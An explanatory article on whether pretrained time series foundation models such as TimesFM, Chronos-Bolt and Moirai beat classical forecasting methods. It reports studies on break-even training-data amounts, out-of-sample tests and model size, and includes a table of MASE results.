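A ranking of foundation models doesn't show whether any of them beats a simpler method. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman (2026) complains that developers often implement statistical methods badly, choose them selectively or leave them out. Classical methods also seem to do better when the test data is new. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared them with Google's TimesFM-3 on series recorded after its documented training data ends. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3.

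The difference was not statistically significant, and the test consisted mostly of a small number of economic series with strong trends. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because the model extended a recent movement far beyond what followed, as it did with the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that most pretrained models did no better than a standard econometric model at forecasting stock-market volatility, another difficult field.

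Newer data is also an imperfect test, because a model may still have learned the domain well in pretraining (*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, 2026). Newer data can also differ in difficulty. In Yang and colleagues' data, rainfall from 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than earlier rainfall from the same group of stations, and this gap was about twice the difference they were trying to measure.

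### When classical methods overtake pretrained ones

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much of a dataset's own history a classical method needs to catch up. They used 30 datasets, each reduced to one series, and six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families. The classical side consisted of a seasonal-naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They trained these four on the most recent 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the training data. The break-even point is the smallest amount at which the best classical method matches the best zero-shot model:

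$$n^* = \min\{n : \text{Error}_{\text{classical}}(n) \le \text{Error}_{\text{zero-shot}}\}$$

On 16 datasets, no classical method ever caught up. On six, a classical method caught up using at most 5 per cent of the data (between 21 and 6,324 values). On the other eight, a classical method needed at least 20 per cent (between 24 and 22,177 values). The table gives MASE for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Best zero-shot model | Best classical method, all training data | Break-even point |
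|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 0.381 | 1.291 | None |
| Electricity use, hourly | 0.369 | 0.454 | None |
| US economic indicators, monthly | 0.638 | 0.594 | 21 values |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.742 | 1.615 | 91 values |
| M3 competition, monthly | 2.061 | 0.602 | 24 values |
| Sunspots, daily | 0.661 | 0.683 | 22,177 values |

On the sunspot data, a classical method beat the pretrained model with half of the training data, but the pretrained model led again with all of it.

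These thresholds measure only the amount of training data. Every method could use the whole history when it made a forecast, so the thresholds don't show how many observations a user needs in total. Jerome and Simon didn't tune the classical methods, and fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most the latest 200 values, which favours the pretrained models. They also didn't check whether those models had trained on any of the 30 datasets, many of which have been public for years.

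The one rule that held up is that a zero-shot forecast is the best starting point for a series with fewer than 700 training values and a visible seasonal pattern. A shop with eighteen months of daily sales has about 550 values, so the rule would apply if its sales follow a weekly cycle. Ten datasets met both conditions, and on five of them a classical method caught up once it had more of the history. For other series, Jerome and Simon recommend a short trial. A classifier using measured features of the series, such as length and noise, predicted the outcome correctly for only 40 per cent of datasets, while always guessing that the pretrained model stays ahead would have been right for 53 per cent.

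Larger pretrained models did better in the Moirai family but not in the Chronos-Bolt family. Moirai's average MASE fell from 1.24 to 1.08 to 1.04 as it grew from 14 million to 91 million to 311 million parameters. Chronos-Bolt scored 0.88 with 48 million parameters and 0.90 with 205 million.

### A small model trained on the target

In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) recorded one home's daily electricity use for two years. They trained SAMFormer, a network with 49,500 parameters, from scratch on that data and fine-tuned a TimesFM model with 500 million parameters on the same data. Using 128 days to forecast the next 128, SAMFormer had a mean absolute error of 4.28 over five runs, compared with 4.49 for the fine-tuned TimesFM and 4.63 for TimesFM without fine-tuning.

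The model with a ten-thousandth of the parameters therefore did better, though by only 5 per cent and on a single household. The result also depends on the choice of pretrained model. With the same history and forecast length, TiRex had a zero-shot error of 3.78, lower than that of either trained model. TiRex has about 35 million parameters, a fourteenth as many as TimesFM.
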